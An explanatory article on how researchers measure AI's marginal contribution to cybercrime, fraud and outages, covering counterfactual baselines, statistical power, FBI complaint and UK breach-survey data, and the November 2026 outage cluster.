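# Detecting AI's marginal contribution to fraud, cyberattacks, misinformation and accidents

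## What it means for AI to add to an existing harm

Fraud, cyberattacks, misinformation and accidents were common before modern artificial intelligence (AI), and their recorded rates change from year to year for many reasons. Criminals now use AI systems to write scam messages and look for flaws in software, propagandists use them to produce text and images, and some cars drive themselves. Banks, security firms and carmakers also use AI to prevent these harms. The marginal contribution of AI to a harm is the amount that occurs with AI minus the amount that would have occurred without it, so it can be positive, zero or negative. Researchers have tried to measure it by counting cases that involved AI, by comparing periods, places and groups of people, and by running experiments.

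*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the AI governance institute GovAI, estimates that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate covers both attacks on computers and online fraud. If AI raised that total by 20 percent, it would add $100 billion a year, while a 2 percent rise would add $10 billion and a 0.2 percent rise $1 billion. These amounts matter to policy, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as "severe harm", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, uses a threshold of $1 billion. But the interval around the estimate is $900 billion wide, and the report concludes that nobody could detect such increases directly in the damage data. The percentages are uncertain too,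 because an extra $100 billion would double the damage if the true total is $100 billion but raise it by only 10 percent if the total is $1 trillion.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

The estimate is a sum of three parts, and each mixes data with judgement.

For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues started from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43 percent of firms had a breach or attack, 16 percent of those had a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files, and the worst incident cost each such firm £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three gives about $726 per firm. Because the survey covered the cost of only the worst incident, they tripled the figure to allow for the others, which they call a subjective judgement. They then multiplied by 1.4 million UK firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to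 the world's. This gives about $176 billion, which they report as roughly $200 billion. The total depends heavily on the tripling, because firms that noticed any attack had about 20 a year. It would be about $59 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if every attack cost as much as the worst.

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, which covered six kinds of cybercrime. Losses averaged $49 per adult per year, counting the great majority who lost nothing. They adjusted this average for inflation, divided it by the six kinds' share of all cybercrime against individuals, and scaled the result to the US adult population and then, by economic output, to the world. They give that share as about 30 percent in one place and as 14 percent, for 2024, in another. They used 30 percent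 in their calculation, which gives about $200 billion. Using 14 percent would give about $440 billion.

The remaining $100 billion is spending on prevention. Market research firms put global security spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The GovAI team took $200 billion as a midpoint and assumed that half of it went on cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. The interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion reflects the three authors' uncertainty and was not calculated from the inputs. They left out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and victims' distress.

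The 27 estimates that Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest, $22.5 trillion, or about 22 percent of world output, came from a 2018 RAND Corporation model that took losses from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and applied them to whole sectors of the economy. By comparison, an estimate accurate to within a factor of about five is progress, but it is still far too coarse to detect a change of 2 percent, or even 20 percent.

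### Two outcomes, one of them never observed

Suppose all these problems went away, and an accountant could list every dollar that cybercriminals took last year. AI's marginal contribution would still not be on the list, because it is a difference between two outcomes for the same people in the same year:

marginal contribution = harm with AI − harm without AI

AI's marginal contribution to a harm is the difference between the harm that occurred with the AI available and the harm that would have occurred to the same people or places without it. Researchers can observe only the first. Better record-keeping makes that measurement more precise, but the second must still be inferred. Researchers therefore need a baseline, meaning the level of harm to expect without the AI, from another source, such as last year's figures, a country where few people had the AI tool, or a group of volunteers whom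 an experimenter kept away from it. Any of these can be a poor substitute for the missing outcome.

Some researchers build the baseline from expert estimates instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can estimate every parameter of an attack scenario for a world where nobody uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They draw on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, then estimate how much risk the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to attacks such as phishing and ransomware. Its estimates of added risk assume that every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. Actual attackers may use it little or badly, so the estimates are closer to a ceiling than to a measurement of the risk AI has added so far.

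How the difference is expressed also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends absolute amounts over percentages, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, the 0.2 percent in the GovAI figures sounds negligible but amounts to a billion dollars a year.

### Four questions about the same fraud

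People arguing about AI and crime often confuse four questions that can have very different answers. Did the offender use AI? Did AI cause the loss in this case? Did offenders' use of AI increase total losses? And did AI increase total losses after accounting for defenders' use of it?

In one year, 1,000 of a bank's one million customers lose money to criminals who impersonate the bank in messages. Investigators establish that the criminals wrote 400 of the successful messages with a chatbot. These 400 are AI-labelled cases, meaning that somebody has recorded them as involving AI, whether or not AI changed the outcome. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI featured in 40 percent of these frauds.

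One of the 400 victims had just lost his card and would have answered any message with the bank's name on it, so the criminals' use of AI made no difference in his case. If 300 of the victims are like him, and the other 100 would have seen through the clumsy template the gang used the year before, then AI caused those 100 losses, in the ordinary sense that without it these people would have kept their money.

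The gang's use of AI added 60 victims to the total, not 100, because without a chatbot the gang would have spent part of its time telephoning other customers, and 40 of them would have fallen for the scam. The bank also uses AI, to hold back suspicious payments. If neither the gang nor the bank had used AI, 1,030 customers would have lost money, so AI on both sides together lowered the total by 30.

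| Who has AI | Customers who lose money | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and bank | 1,000 | Yes |
| Bank only | 940 | No |
| Neither | 1,030 | No |

So the same year of fraud yields 400, 100, plus 60 and minus 30, and all four numbers are right, but finding each one requires different evidence. Investigators can get to 400 by examining messages. To get to 100, they would have to know what each victim would have done after receiving a different message. The last two figures require totals for circumstances that never occurred. Investigators cannot work out those totals from the 1,000 real cases, because people such as the 40 whom the gang never telephoned do not appear in any file.

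Both plus 60 and minus 30 are marginal contributions. The first comes from removing AI from criminals only, the second from removing it from everyone, and a study has to specify which it measures. In real cybercrime, Lukosiute and colleagues point out, AI could raise the share of people who become victims, raise the average loss per victim, or create new kinds of crime, such as attacks on AI services themselves. A count of victims would miss a rise in average losses. Lukosiute and colleagues also expect AI defences to spread unevenly, because large companies and rich countries do most of the security spending. Total losses could then fall while small firms, hospitals and poorer countries lose more than before.

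### Reading a change in the figures

Most of the evidence on these questions consists of changes in numbers, and readers need a few statistical terms to interpret them.

The bank's 1,000 victims are a count. Suppose that a year earlier it had 900 victims among 750,000 customers. The count has gone up, but the rate, which is the count divided by the number of customers, has gone down from 1.2 per thousand to 1 per thousand. The denominator, the number the count is divided by, may be customers or messages for fraud and miles driven for road accidents. Researchers often have a count of harms but no good denominator, so they cannot tell whether an increase comes from more danger or more activity.

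A confounder is another influence on the harm that varies with AI use, so its effect looks like AI's. If thieves stole the bank's customer list in the same spring that the gang got its chatbot, fraud would jump and people might blame the chatbot. Changes in reporting can mislead similarly. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, a former head of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime in the United States, estimated that 10 to 12 percent of victims complain. If that share rose from 10 to 12 percent, complaints would rise by a fifth with no increase in crime, and a fifth is also the size of the increase that would be worth $100 billion.

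Then there is chance. In the American survey behind the GovAI estimate, 1.08 percent of about 10,000 adults had lost money to bank or card fraud, which accounted for $38 of the $49 average loss. A different 10,000 adults would have given a slightly different percentage. The standard error is the typical size of such accidental differences. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 0.10 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors to either side gives a 95 percent confidence interval, in this case 0.88 to 1.29 percent. If researchers repeated the survey many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share. (The 90 percent interval around the $500 billion is a different sort of thing, a statement of the authors' own uncertainty with no repeated sampling behind it.)

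Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose a second survey of 10,000 adults a year later found that bank and card fraud, the most expensive crime in the survey, had risen by a fifth, to 1.30 percent. The rise would be 0.22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.15. That is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual level, so the researchers would have to report no significant change. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened unless the study had enough statistical power, the probability of finding an effect of a given size if it exists. A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show whether the chatbot or the stolen customer list caused the rise.

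### The origin of "marginal risk" in AI policy

Engineers compared new dangers with existing ones long before anyone applied the idea to AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as a forerunner.

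In AI policy, the term caught on during a dispute over open models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer cannot take them back. Critics pointed to what criminals might do with open models, and defenders replied that criminals could already do most of it without them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others urged people to consider the risk of open models relative to closed ones or to older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned this advice into a six-step procedure. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents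 evidence of what open models add and considers how easily new defences could deal with it. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, they added, but could not show an increased risk on their own. In their own assessments of two cases, they judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill produce them of a particular person, and there were already documented victims. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too.

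The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and concerns the open models of that time. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a spying campaign that used its model Claude. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, the attackers had Claude query databases by itself and sort the findings by their intelligence value. The case does not refute the 2024 judgement, because Claude is a closed model and the task was different, but it shows how fast the facts behind such a judgement can change.

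The US government took up the concept within months. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, defined the marginal risks of open weights as the risks they add beyond those of closed models or other technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later.

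Marginal risk and marginal contribution are closely related and differ mostly in timing. A risk analyst deciding whether to release a model estimates the harm it may add, while researchers studying fraud, attacks and crashes try to establish what harm AI has already added.

### Baselines with and without earlier models

"Without AI" can now mean two things. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reports that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

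OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies measure added risk against different baselines. For help with biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for novel weapons, but with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so the two "pre-AI" baselines differ in whether they include chatbots. Both policies also consider rival models. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems already pose. The NTIA also counted only the risks that future open models would add to those of models already released, though it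 warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

The choice of baseline can determine whether AI's added harm crosses a threshold. Suppose cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and five models are released in turn, each raising the damage by 4 percent over the level left by the previous ones. Measured against a post-AI baseline, the first model adds $20 billion and the fifth about $23 billion, so each is far below a $100 billion threshold. Measured against a pre-AI baseline, the five together add about $108 billion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of compounding, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that with shifting baselines the overall risk may rise undetected.

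Empirical studies have the same ambiguity, usually unintentionally. A comparison of fraud before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 starts from a nearly pre-AI baseline. A comparison around the release of a model in 2026 starts from a baseline in which criminals and banks have already used several generations of chatbots. If fraud does not change after that release, the new model may have added nothing, but AI as a whole may still have added a great deal.

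## How large an effect must be before the data can show it

If fraud figures stay flat after a model's release, the model may still have added some fraud, but too little to detect in those figures. Researchers can calculate in advance the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80 percent. At that power, if AI had an effect of that size, about four in five such studies would produce a statistically significant result.

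### The rule of 2.8 standard errors

An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which leaves a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm on each side.

Suppose AI truly raises fraud by some amount, and many teams estimate that amount with equally noisy data. Their estimates will scatter around the truth in a bell curve. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the estimates will fall short of the threshold, so the power is only 50 percent. To get 80 percent of them over the threshold, the true effect has to be larger by 0.84 standard errors, because 20 percent of a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So:

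minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives the same figure and shows how quickly power falls for smaller effects. A study has about 50 percent power if the true effect is 2 standard errors, 17 percent if it is 1, and 10 percent if it is 0.65.

The survey of 10,000 American adults found that 1.08 percent had lost money to bank or card fraud. A repeat of the survey would have a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.42 points. The share of adults losing money to this fraud would therefore have to rise by nearly 40 percent in a year before researchers could expect to detect the increase.

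The multiplier of 2.8 applies when researchers know the standard error. With a short series, they have to estimate it from the same few points, which may lie close together by chance and make the data look less noisy than they are. Statisticians allow for this by replacing the bell curve with the *t* distribution, which gives a wider margin. The multiplier is 2.9 if researchers estimate the noise from 31 observations, 3.1 with 11 observations, and about 5.7 with three, which is twice the usual value.

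### What makes the standard error large

In the simplest model of a count, a Poisson process, harms happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of the count is then the square root of its average. The bank in the earlier example would have had 940 defrauded customers if the criminals had not used AI, so chance alone would give its yearly count a standard deviation of about 31. A comparison of two years has a standard error of √2 × 31, or about 43, and a minimum detectable effect of about 120 victims, which is twice the 60 that the gang's chatbot added.

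Real frauds are not independent, because one gang sends the same message to thousands of people. If the bank's 940 victims came from 94 campaigns with ten victims each, the standard deviation would be 10 × √94, or about 97, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 380 victims, or 40 percent of the baseline. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed. A researcher who treats them as Poisson counts will report a standard error less than a third of the correct one.

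Successive periods also resemble each other. A bad month for fraud tends to follow another bad month because the same gangs are still using the same stolen lists. Suppose the correlation between one month and the next is 0.5 and halves with each additional month of separation. Three years of monthly figures then estimate the average level about as precisely as 12 independent months would, and the standard error is about 1.7 times that of 36 independent months.

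The largest problem with national totals is usually that they vary widely from year to year. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. If those were independent events, chance would move the total by only about 1,000, or 0.1 percent. But the figures change by far more than that, as criminals invent schemes, police raid scam centres and victims learn where to complain. ASIS's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years* reported that in 2022 losses rose by about half while complaints fell by 5 percent. Gathering more complaints within each year does not reduce this variation, so researchers need more years of data or a comparison group that goes through the same swings.

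Losses are harder to track than victims because a small share of cases accounts for much of the money. In 2025, investment fraud made up 7 percent of complaints and 41 percent of losses, while phishing and spoofing made up 19 percent of complaints and 1 percent of losses. Losses in smaller categories can also jump for no visible reason. Losses from goods that never arrived or that buyers never paid for rose from $310 million in 2023 to $785 million in 2024, though complaints fell 2 percent. They then dropped to $503 million in 2025, though complaints rose 14 percent. Malware complaints doubled in 2025 while losses grew fourteenfold, probably because of a handful of very large cases.

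The same is true worldwide. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high-end estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017. That equals 2 percent of their figure for all cybercrime in a year, so one such attack coming in December instead of January could hide a real rise of that size or look like one.

### What the FBI's loss totals could reveal

IC3's annual loss figures are among the most quoted on online crime, and they cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The FBI report gives the totals from 2020 onwards, and PropertyCasualty360's *Top 5 types of cybercrimes and how they've evolved* (2024) gives the 2019 total.

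| Year | Reported losses ($ billion) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.5 | |
| 2020 | 4.2 | 20% |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 64% |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 2023 | 12.5 | 21% |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 33% |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 26% |

A researcher could test whether AI raised losses in 2023, the first full year after the release, by comparing them with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a forecast from the three preceding growth rates. Because growth compounds, logarithms are easier to work with. The natural logarithms of the three growth factors (1.20, 1.64 and 1.49) are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.40. Their average is 0.36, which corresponds to 43 percent growth, and their standard deviation is 0.161.

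A forecast for 2023 can be wrong because 2023 has its own swing, and also because three years give only a rough idea of average growth. Together these give

standard error = 0.161 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.186

Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.52, and e^0.52 is 1.68. So AI would have had to raise the year's losses by about 68 percent for this method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The forecast without AI is $14.8 billion, so AI would have had to add about $10 billion in its first year. Even this estimate is too low, because it treats the noise as known. With the multiplier of 5.7 for three observations, AI would have had to nearly triple the losses.

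Reported losses in 2023 were 15 percent below the forecast. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 62 percent below to 89 percent above, so the data are compatible with AI having prevented more than half of the losses and with AI having almost doubled them. The 20 percent increase that Lukosiute and colleagues associate with $100 billion of extra damage worldwide lies well inside that range. The 4 percent of losses in 2025 that came from complaints mentioning AI does too, even if none of those losses would have happened without AI.

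Waiting for more data does not solve this problem. A forecast for 2025 from the same three growth rates has to run three years ahead, and an error in the average growth rate compounds each year. By the rule of 2.8, AI would have had to triple the 2025 losses for the method to have 80 percent power. AI's effect may also have grown over those years, but waiting helps only if the effect grew faster than the uncertainty in the forecast.

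Losses grew by an average of 43 percent a year in the three years before ChatGPT and 27 percent a year in the three years after. This slowdown is weak evidence that AI reduced fraud, for example by helping banks more than criminals. The difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. The earlier period includes the pandemic, when much of daily life moved online. In 2024 the FBI also began notifying people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams, which it estimates saved victims about $226 million in 2025.

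Even the direction of the change depends on which trend the researcher assumes. Losses grew by an average of $2.3 billion a year before ChatGPT and $3.5 billion a year after. That is faster than expected if losses would otherwise have kept growing by a constant dollar amount, but slower than expected if they would have kept growing by a constant percentage. Three growth rates are too few to show which baseline is better, and growth might have slowed even more without AI.

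Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking criminals' use of AI more directly, through indicators such as AI-generated code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, or changes in how many people fraud operations employ. These indicators could be less noisy than total damage, but researchers would still have to establish how they relate to it.

### A survey with a known error

A large survey of victims avoids some of these problems. It asks a random sample every year, so its results do not depend on who decides to complain, and researchers can calculate its sampling error. The GovAI estimate draws on one such survey, run by DSIT, the British department for science and technology. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) over-represented some kinds of firm among its 2,180 businesses, so the statisticians weighted the answers. This reduced the precision to that of a simple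 random sample of 1,326, the effective sample size.

The standard error of the 43 percent breach rate is √(0.43 × 0.57/1,326), or 1.36 percentage points. The difference between two such surveys has a standard error of 1.9 points, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 5.4 points. Comparing two surveys could therefore reveal a rise from 43 to a little over 48 percent, a relative increase of about 12.5 percent, whereas the FBI totals required an increase of at least 68 percent.

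The survey has already detected one change that large. DSIT reported that the share of businesses with a breach or attack fell 7 points, from 50 percent the year before to 43 percent, while AI tools were spreading. The share was still 43 percent in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). With samples of this size, the 95 percent interval around that zero difference is roughly plus or minus 3.7 points, so a rise of more than about a tenth in the share is unlikely. This null result is far more informative than any from the FBI series, but it does not isolate AI's effect, because firms' defences and criminals' habits also changed between the surveys.

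This precision applies only to the share of firms that noticed any attack. A firm counts once whether it noticed one attack or fifty, so the number of attacks could double without changing the 43 percent. Changes in rarer events are also harder to detect. About 3 percent of businesses reported ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, and the minimum detectable effect for that share is about 1.9 points, or over 60 percent of the baseline. Changes in costs are harder still to detect. In the 2025/2026 survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach was £0 and the 95th percentile was £4,000. DSIT warned in 2025 that a sample like this may miss the most damaging incidents because they affect very few organisations.

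Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many firms, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To detect a rise of 2 percent in the breach rate, from 43 to 43.9 percent, DSIT would need an effective sample of about 52,000 businesses each year, about 39 times what it had. It would also have to keep its questions the same. DSIT changed its cybercrime questions so much for the 2023/2024 survey that it cannot compare the answers with earlier ones, which leaves a series of three surveys.

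### Why significant results from weak studies mislead

A study with little statistical power will usually miss a real effect, and when it does find one, its estimate will be badly wrong.

In the FBI example, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.186 from zero on the logarithmic scale, which means an increase of at least 44 percent or a decrease of at least 31 percent. If AI really raised losses by 20 percent, an accurate estimate would not be significant. Researchers would get a significant result only if their data happened to exaggerate the effect at least twofold or show a large decrease instead.

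Gelman and Carlin propose two quantities to describe this. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Their method applied to the FBI forecast, with the optimistic standard error of 0.186, gives these results:

| True increase in losses due to AI | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
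|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 38% | 22 |
| 20% | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 68% | 80% | Almost none | 1.1 |

If AI truly raised losses by 2 percent, a statistically significant estimate would get the direction of the effect right only slightly more than half the time. If the true increase were 20 percent, the direction would almost always be right, but the estimate would on average be two and a half times the true increase.

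Gelman and Carlin developed the method after a 2007 study of 2,972 people by Kanazawa, which found that 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48 percent for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, but earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found effects of around 1 percentage point or less. The standard error of Kanazawa's comparison was 3.3 points, so no estimate below 6.5 points could have been significant. Gelman and Carlin calculated that if the true difference was 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and exaggerate the difference eightfold.

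The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own estimate is the number in doubt. There is little to draw on for AI and crime, so the best a researcher can do is try several values, as in the table. Gelman has since become less fond of the whole framework. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (Gelman, 2016), he calls statistical significance a bad way to summarise data and says that he would not typically use these tools himself. But the problem he and Carlin describe does not go away if researchers stop testing for significance, as long as journals and newspapers prefer striking estimates to dull ones.

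Comparing many places at once gives researchers more data, but often not enough. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues tested this in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* (2020), using opioid deaths in the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016. They simulated laws that came into force in different states at different times, added effects of a known size to the death rates, and tried to recover those effects with the statistical models that policy researchers commonly use. With many of the models, they correctly detected an effect less than 10 percent of the time. Many also produced too many false alarms because their standard errors were too small.

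The choice of model made a large difference. Linear models that predict each state's deaths from the previous year's did best overall, though researchers rarely use them to evaluate state policies. An earlier simulation of gun laws and firearm deaths had also favoured such models. Some other common choices were off by 60 to 160 percent on average. Griffin and colleagues had 900 observations of deaths, which officials record far more completely than fraud, and knew exactly when each simulated law began. Researchers studying AI seldom have any of these advantages.

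### How much a null result is worth

A null result should make people less confident that AI has had an effect, and Bayes' rule says by how much. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that AI has raised fraud by some specified amount and that it has had no effect. A study with 10 percent power to detect that amount finds nothing significant. If the effect is real, the study had a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. If it is not, the chance was 95 percent, since the test gives false alarms 5 percent of the time. The probability that the effect is real is now

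(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

So the regulator should lower the probability only from 50 percent to 49 percent. A null result from a study with 80 percent power would have lowered it to 17 percent. It would take 29 independent null results from studies with 10 percent power to lower it that far, and studies that all use the same FBI figures are not independent.

Positive results from low-power studies are also weaker evidence. If an effect has a 50 percent chance of being real, a significant finding raises that to 67 percent at 10 percent power and to 94 percent at 80 percent power. These figures assume that the researchers ran one test and would have published either way. If they tried several start dates and reported only the one that gave a significant result, the false alarm rate is above 5 percent and the finding may be almost no evidence of an effect.

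Statistical power depends on the size of the effect. The same null result can be strong evidence against a doubling of fraud and no evidence against a 5 percent rise, so readers of a study that "found no effect" most need to know which effect sizes it can rule out. A confidence interval shows this. An interval of plus or minus 3.7 points around a breach rate of 43 percent is narrow enough to be useful to a regulator, but an interval of minus 62 to plus 89 percent on fraud losses is so wide that a regulator would need other evidence.

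### Clusters and the outages of November 2026

A researcher could plan the comparisons described so far. People also notice patterns after the fact, and chance produces more of these than most of us expect.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes a series of technical failures at well-known American institutions between 11 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for over four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had failures within days. Many people suspected a common cause, and AI was an obvious candidate. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link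 between the failures or of a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, tried to work out how unlikely the November cluster of disruptions was. He counted nine significant disruptions at nationally important institutions from 12 to 17 November. Searching back over 90 days, he found no other six-day period with more than two. But he chose the six-day window and the definition after seeing the cluster, and he admits that his list of earlier periods is not exhaustive. The definition is also hard to apply consistently. One of his lists for November has eight incidents and another has nine, and a sign-in fault on Marriott's website might not have made the national news in a quieter week.

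The outage tracker Downdetector uses a fixed threshold for a large outage, more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day, and records a little over one a week on average. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, one November week had four, but two other weeks in the past year had more. The count for the previous 30 days was typical, and large outages had become rarer since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, thought the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

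An invented case shows how ordinary such coincidences are. Suppose outages are independent and happen once a week on average. The Poisson formula gives the probability that a particular week has five or more:

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037

That is about 1 in 270, which would be surprising for a week picked in advance, but nobody picks the week in advance. The probability that at least one of the 52 weeks in a year has five or more outages is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁵², or about 17 percent, and 63 percent of years have a week with four or more. If people would be equally struck by any seven-day stretch, whichever day it starts on, the chance that a year contains one with five or more outages rises to nearly half.

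Downdetector recorded two weeks with more than four large outages, and independent outages at this rate would usually produce fewer such weeks in one year. Real outages probably cluster somewhat, since many companies depend on the same networks and cloud services. That would make clusters more common than the Poisson formula implies, so a single cluster would be even weaker evidence of something new.

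The outages still had causes, and AI may have contributed to some of them. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after this patching. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch for the outages more generally. But Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed the reporting on nine incidents and found an explicit connection to patching only in the NSA's.

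An investigation can establish what caused one failure, but whether AI has increased outages overall depends on how many there would have been without it. That number includes any outages that attackers would have caused by exploiting flaws that engineers fixed after AI helped find them. Downdetector's count could reveal only a large change. If there were one large outage a week, the rate would have to rise by more than half from one year to the next for a comparison of the two years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, even if outages never clustered.

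## Counting the cases in which AI was used

The most direct way to look for AI's effect on crime is to count the crimes that involved it. Fluctuations in national crime totals don't obscure this count, but someone first has to recognise that AI was used. Victims can report it, software can look for it in the text of messages, and researchers can read what offenders tell each other.

### Victims' reports

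The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center labelled 22,364 of its 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 (2.2 percent) as AI-related. These accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3 percent). The FBI applies the label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has established that the offender used it. A father who paid a ransom after hearing his daughter's cloned voice would be left out of the count if he wrote only that somebody had imitated her. A woman who put her savings into a fake AI company would fit the definition even if the fraudster used no AI.

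Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71 percent, of the AI-labelled losses. Losses from all investment fraud came to more than $8 billion, and the FBI concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the same gap could also arise if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults and asked those whose households had lost money to a scam in 2025 which features on a list the scam had. Twelve percent of these victims said that it included AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording), more than five times the FBI's share. One reason for the difference is that the FBI's total includes complaints about data breaches and threats as well as scams. Another is probably that Gallup's respondents only had to answer yes, while people complaining to the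 FBI had to bring up AI themselves.

Gallup estimates that 15.1 million adults lost money to scams that year. If 12 percent of them encountered AI, that is about 1.8 million people, or some 80 for every AI-labelled complaint to the FBI. Most victims never contact the authorities, and those who do tend to have lost more. Victims reported only 3 percent of scams under $125 to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, but 20 percent of those costing $2,000 or more. AI fraud that takes small sums from many people would therefore hardly appear in the federal figures.

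Gallup's estimate of 12 percent is not very precise. About a tenth of respondents had a scam to describe, so the estimate is based on roughly 500 cases. Its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. A second survey would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase only if the true share had risen to nearly 18 percent.

Chance hardly affects the FBI's count. If complaints were independent, a rise of 3 percent from one year to the next would be detectable. But such a rise could occur because more victims recognise a cloned voice or think to mention AI.

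### Cases from the news

Other counts are based on news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects reports that people submit, and its editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories as incidents or hazards. These collections are good for finding out what kinds of harm occur, but their counts of how often each kind occurs depend heavily on what reporters find interesting.

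The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) is an entry in that monitor. It records press coverage of a study as one "AI Incident", although the researchers examined hundreds of thousands of emails from a period of more than three years. The incident therefore represents a vast number of messages, and the entry lists no victim or loss. According to its automatically written summary, AI generates over half of all spam and malicious emails, but the researchers found a majority only for spam. The monitor would not have counted this incident without press coverage, however many such emails criminals sent.

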